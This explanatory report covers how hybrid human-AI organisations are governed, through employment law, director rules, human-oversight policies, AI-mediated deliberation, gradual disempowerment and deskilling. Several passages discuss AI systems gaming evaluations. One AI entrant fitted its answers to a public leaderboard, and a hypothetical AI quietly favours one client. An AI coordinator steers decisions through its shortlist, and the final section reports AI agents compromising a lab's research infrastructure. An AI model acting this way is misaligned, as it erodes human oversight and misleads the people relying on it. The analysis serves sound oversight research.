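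When deciding whether someone is an employee, courts in many countries look at who controls the work in practice, and a written statement that she is self-employed doesn't settle the question. If the charity's AI coordinator sets a driver's hours, plans his route and checks when he arrives, that counts as control by the charity. An organisation that replaces its supervisors with an AI may even produce better evidence of control, because the AI records every instruction.

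Accountability is much less clear on a site such as RentAHuman. The person behind the AI agent may be the client, the site may control enough of the work to be an employer, or the worker may be genuinely self-employed. The Platform Work Directive presumes that the worker is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her, unless the platform proves otherwise. This presumption helps her only if the platform, rather than an anonymous customer's AI agent, controls her work.

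The company that sells the software can also be sued. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claimed that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether the software had discriminated. If such claims succeed, suppliers will have to share the cost of faults that perhaps only they can fix.

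### Why must directors be human?

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be "a natural person". Britain requires at least one human director in each company, and Germany requires every member of a public company's management board to be human.

Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, which the law enforces by holding them liable. If a director takes the company's money, shareholders can sue and a court can order her to repay it, but an AI has no money to repay. Since 1996, Delaware's courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to their attention. A board that let an AI coordinator run the business and asked for no reports could breach this duty.

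A board can still delegate a great deal. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen experts. It is unclear whether an AI's report would count, because the statute refers to persons. Directors would have less reason to question the AI if its report did count, and would have to find someone willing to vouch for its work if it didn't.

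Delaware's rule guarantees that somebody has formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's sense, but it can't guarantee that they have real authority. Three people can fully satisfy the rule by approving everything an AI proposes without investigating any of it. The rule also covers only corporations. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that people could set up an American limited liability company so that software in effect controlled it, without any human members. Other scholars dispute this, and his argument would need to be tested in court.

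### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) challenges the assumption, shared by nearly all of these rules, that a human overseer makes an AI safer to use. Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government software, and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight they require. The policies then do harm by making it acceptable to use software that would otherwise look too flawed. The overseer takes the blame for wrong decisions, and the agency can answer every criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision.

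Green wrote about governments, but his argument applies to employers too. Suppose an AI recommends dismissals and 20% of its recommendations are wrong. Few boards would let it dismiss people unsupervised. If a lawyer assures the board that a manager will review each case, the board may agree, even though nobody knows whether the manager can spot the AI's mistakes. If she catches a quarter of them, 15% of the AI's recommendations will still lead to wrongful dismissals, and the review requirement will have made an unacceptable system look acceptable.

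Green's criticism is strong because the evidence on human review is so mixed, even for reviewers as skilled as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study. But it is weaker where an employer would use the software anyway, because even a weak right to human review can then be better than none. Uber used its fraud software at a large scale, and without Article 22 the three drivers would have had one less way to challenge the result.

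Another reply is that rules can demand proof that the oversight works, as Green himself proposes. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and he wants the public to be able to examine both before the agency starts. The Uber judgment applied a modest version of this idea, because Uber lost when it couldn't show that its reviewers had done anything substantial. But the judgment came years after the drivers had lost their accounts, whereas Green wants the proof beforehand.

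An employer could test the people who review its dismissals by mixing 40 old cases, 20 of which had turned out to be unjustified, into their ordinary work. The reviewers would have the usual files and the usual amount of time. If they rejected 16 of the unjustified dismissals and only one of the others, the employer would have reasonable evidence that they could do the job. If they rejected only three of the unjustified ones, it would know that their approval was a poor safeguard. The regulator or the workers' representatives should choose the cases, because the employer could pick easy ones.

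Such tests would be a burden for a charity with 30 staff, which may not have dismissed 40 people in its history. Small organisations could share a set of cases, or leave dismissals to a person from the start. A good test result wouldn't show that the AI should be recommending dismissals. If the AI proposes 50 unjustified dismissals a year and the reviewers stop 80% of them, ten people still lose their jobs wrongly. The employer would need to compare this with the number of people its human managers used to dismiss wrongly, which few employers are likely to have counted.

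The AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system "effectively", but it doesn't specify what share of errors they must catch. That duty starts in about fourteen months, and employers can use the time to find out what share their overseers catch.

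## Who sets the goals, and can human authority last?

Even an overseer who catches every mistake only holds an AI coordinator to rules that somebody chose. Governing a hybrid organisation means choosing its goals, changing the AI coordinator's mandate, appointing and replacing the AI, and settling disputes about its decisions. People need enough knowledge to use these powers, and an organisation can lose that knowledge without anyone deciding to give it up.

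### Who should hold these powers?

The power to change the mandate needs the most protection, because whoever holds it can use it to take the other powers. If the charity's manager could amend the mandate alone, she could let the AI coordinator dismiss people without asking anyone, and the trustees might not find out until a year later.

Replacing the AI is a bigger step than replacing a supervisor, because a new model may immediately start handling all 1,000 of the week's decisions differently. The supplier, which the charity doesn't control, can also force a change by withdrawing the old model.

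| Holder | Reason to give them power over the AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | They lose money if it fails | They may accept harm to others that costs them nothing |
| Boards | They answer for the organisation and can demand information | They meet a few times a year and may rely on the AI's own reports |
| Workers | They see its mistakes every day | They may resist a change that helps customers but threatens jobs |
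| Members of a cooperative or club | The organisation exists for them | Few may turn up to vote |

At Andon Market, Andon Labs held all four powers. German law gives workers a larger share of these powers. An employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, before introducing technology that can monitor them. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives also hold half the seats on the supervisory board, although shareholders' representatives can usually win a tied vote.

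The charity could leave the goals and the mandate with the trustees and let the volunteers elect someone to hear appeals alongside the treasurer. The clients have the most to lose but no vote, so the trustees should at least consult them before replacing the AI.

### A few human judgements, extended by AI

None of these people have time to examine thousands of decisions. In February 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed that people judge a few cases carefully and competing AIs extend those judgements to the rest.

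Suppose sixty clients want meals from a charity that can cook only fifty. The trustees could judge which client in each pair has the greater need, but there are 1,770 pairs, which would take 88 hours at three minutes each. Under Buterin's scheme, AI systems from several suppliers each rank all sixty clients. The trustees judge 40 pairs drawn at random, which takes two hours, and the charity adopts the ranking that agrees with them most often. Because the suppliers don't know which pairs the trustees will judge, their best strategy is to predict the trustees' judgement on every pair. Forty judgements are enough to reject a bad AI, but they can't reliably distinguish one that agrees with the trustees 85% of the time from one that agrees 80% of the time.

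A trial called Deep Funding applied the idea to about 30 software projects that Ethereum depends on directly, and about 5,000 that those projects depend on. Buterin provided $200,000. kronosapiens (2025), a volunteer who helped design the trial, analysed 611 comparisons by 51 jurors. When two jurors compared the same pair of direct dependencies, they chose the same project 63% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time on the indirect dependencies, which varied more. These figures come from only 60 and 28 pairs respectively.

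Disagreement between jurors limits what spot checks can show. If each juror has the same chance of choosing the better project and their mistakes are unrelated, 63% agreement means that each is right about 75% of the time, so even an AI that always chose the better project would match only about 75% of their votes.

The jurors also overstated the differences between projects by a factor of about three, according to *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer who rebuilt their app. One juror rated Solidity, a programming language for Ethereum, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the software reconciled this rating with everybody's other answers, Solidity would have received roughly a quarter of all the money, but the app gave the juror no way to see this.

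### How could somebody game the spot checks?

An AI can win by learning the jury's answers instead of the jury's values. In the contest thread *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, one entrant let an AI agent read the public leaderboard data and adjust its answers, and another reproduced the published jury weights almost exactly. The rules may well have allowed both, but matching public answers doesn't show that an AI can predict new ones. The organisers should therefore pick the winner using judgements kept secret until entries close.

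Small favours are harder to catch. Suppose one supplier's AI moves a single client from the bottom of the charity's list to the top. That client appears in 59 of the 1,770 pairs, so on average in only one or two of the 40 the trustees judge. So the AI loses a point or two and may still win.

AI can also influence the jurors. The rebuilt app, Verdict, showed them AI-written summaries and a suggested answer for each comparison. The developer had told the model that made the suggestions to depart from an existing ranking less than 10% of the time. Jurors praised the summaries, and people who hardly know a project need some help. But if jurors lean towards the suggestions, any AI that resembles that model will score well. The app could avoid this by recording each juror's answer before it shows the suggestion.

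Only about 20 jurors completed the process in roughly three months. The developer therefore recommends that each project supply an evaluator before it can receive money. These evaluators would know the software well but would have a financial interest in the result.

*Deep Funding* describes a later version in which people bet on the relative value of projects. A jury checks cases where the price is volatile or somebody has paid for a check. This directs human attention to disputed cases, though a charity could hardly ask a hungry client to pay for a check.

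In February 2026, Buterin later objected to "lengthening the feedback distance" between people and AI, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. A jury that judges 40 of 1,770 cases is already quite far from most of the decisions.

### Can AI help people agree on a goal?

Spot checks rely on the trustees broadly agreeing about what matters. If they don't, AI might help them find common ground. Google DeepMind tested this with the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

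*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI mediation works. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts perhaps 32 possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the software uses these predictions to hold a simulated election. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves, criticise the winner, and choose between it and a revised version. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

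The experiments, published in 2024, involved 5,734 people in the UK, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, a modest lead given that 50% would mean no preference. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The AI was built on Chinchilla, a very old model now, so a current one would presumably write better drafts.

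How votes are counted can decide which statement wins. Suppose four of five volunteers would give draft A 9 out of 10 and the fifth would give it 2, while all five would give draft B 7. Draft A has the higher average and wins an ordinary vote, but B wins under a rule that favours the least satisfied person. Tessler and colleagues see the rule as a transparent way to control how much weight a minority gets. Whoever sets it therefore has some of the power to choose goals. In the experiments, the machine at first represented majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but it gave minority views too much weight after processing the critiques.

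*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also cites a 2025 argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation, in which people reason freely with one another. A board that quickly approves a well-written draft may have skipped a debate it needed.

Participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. This would save the trustees time, but they would do less of the thinking about what their charity is for.

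### Who writes the shortlist?

People can keep formal authority while real authority passes to the AI that selects their information and options. Suppose the AI coordinator has found 20 possible sites for a second kitchen. The trustees would score each site from 0 to 100 if they examined it. The AI coordinator scores the sites by driving time, which is unrelated to anything the trustees value. Both sets of scores are spread evenly over the scale.

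If the trustees examine all 20 sites, their choice will score on average about 95 on their own scale and 50 on the AI's. If the AI coordinator shows them only its three favourites, their choice will average 75 on their own scale and 90 on the AI's. The trustees make the decision in both cases, but in the second it reflects the AI's measure more than their own. Adding two of the rejected sites to the shortlist at random would raise the average score on the trustees' scale from 75 to 83. They could also ask the volunteers for a rival shortlist.

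Something similar happened in a later round of Deep Funding. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, projects qualified mainly through an algorithmic process, although 44 from the trial entered without any check. Jurors could not support a project that was missing from the list.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends this worry from single organisations to whole societies. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so people can exert pressure by refusing to cooperate. That pressure weakens as AI takes over these roles. Competition encourages each firm or government to hand over more to AI, since those that keep slower human decision-makers may fall behind. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people's influence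 in another, for example if companies that need few workers use their profits to weaken labour law.

This could happen without any AI being hostile, and there may be no single moment when people lose control. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that even incremental progress in AI could end in an existential catastrophe. The charity is a very small-scale example. Its trustees listen to the volunteers partly because the volunteers could leave. If robots delivered the meals, the volunteers could still complain, but the trustees could ignore them and the meals would still be delivered.

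*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for combining uninterrupted progress in AI with a gradual loss of human power. These two trends may not be able to continue together for long, because AI depends on chip factories, power stations, investors and courts that enforce contracts. A society whose institutions were failing might also stop producing better AI. That would interrupt the process, but the institutional failure would itself be painful.

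Another reply is that people can keep influence without working. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work, but they vote and own property, and governments are careful not to upset them. The law could protect everyone's share of an AI-run economy in the same way. But the officials and police who now enforce pensioners' rights are people, most of whom expect to grow old. Such rights would be much less certain to survive if AI enforced them.

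AI could also help people supervise better. An AI adviser that worked for the volunteers could read the AI coordinator's records and flag cases where the coordinator had treated somebody unfairly. This would help only if the volunteers could choose the adviser and test it themselves.

Nobody can settle this argument with evidence yet, because no society has run mostly on AI. Kulveit and colleagues are more convincing about the incentives than about how large an effect those incentives will have. An organisation that takes their argument seriously could keep depending on its contributors for something it can't easily replace, such as their consent to a change in the mandate.

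### Will people still know enough to judge?

Authority is of little use to people who can't tell good work from bad. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that when AI does junior work, fewer people gain the experience they would later need to check AI's work.

The shortage could take years to appear. Suppose a firm has 20 senior reviewers, two retire each year, and a replacement takes eight years to train. If the firm stops hiring juniors now, those already in training will keep the number steady for eight years. If it starts hiring them again in year ten, the first new reviewers will be ready in year 18, when only two of the senior reviewers remain. The firm could recruit from competitors instead, but not if they have all stopped training people too.

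Learning with AI doesn't necessarily produce worse experts. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of doctors who had learned colonoscopy, one with an AI that highlights suspicious growths and one without. The group that had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. But the study looked back at the records of only six doctors, so the better group may simply have been more talented.

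Experienced people may also lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence, reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four Polish centres. They compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, which could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the researchers did not randomly assign anybody to use AI, so differences between the patients in the two periods, or some other change, may explain it.

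The Norwegian trial *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal. The trial doesn't rule out a moderate, lasting fall to about 23%.

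The timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some patients while using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. This is reassuring for doctors who give up AI for good, but less so for a hospital whose AI suddenly fails, because its doctors would be in the same position as the Polish ones. Both studies concern software that marks growths on a video image, so they provide little evidence on whether a manager who stops planning routes forgets how. The charity could learn that from its switch-off drills.

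### The companies that build AI

AI developers have handed over an unusually large share of their expert work, so they are an early test of whether people can stay in charge. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborates with people in more than 90% of the work, but it isn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

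About 30,000 AI agents were doing this work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens. Another system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reach a person. The software selects these 50 and may well select the right ones, but the people reviewing them face the same problem as trustees with a shortlist unless they also read a random sample of the others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at the company.

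OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An intervention could be a small clarification or a rescue, or something in between, so the figure doesn't show how much the AI depended on human help. High-level planning was a tiny part of what the AI agents produced. This division of work may change, because OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions.

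In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and its leaders paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August they restricted work on the company's Astra model because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the reduction. People could still stop work on a particular model, but the August restriction hardly changed total activity.

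These figures come from the companies themselves, which have reasons to look advanced to investors and careful to governments. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It used an AI classifier to judge whether tasks had succeeded, and excluded those with an uncertain outcome. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies voluntarily release, which is patchy.

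Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its employees', according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. These evaluators could check how often people reject or change Claude's proposals, and whether those people could still have done the work themselves.
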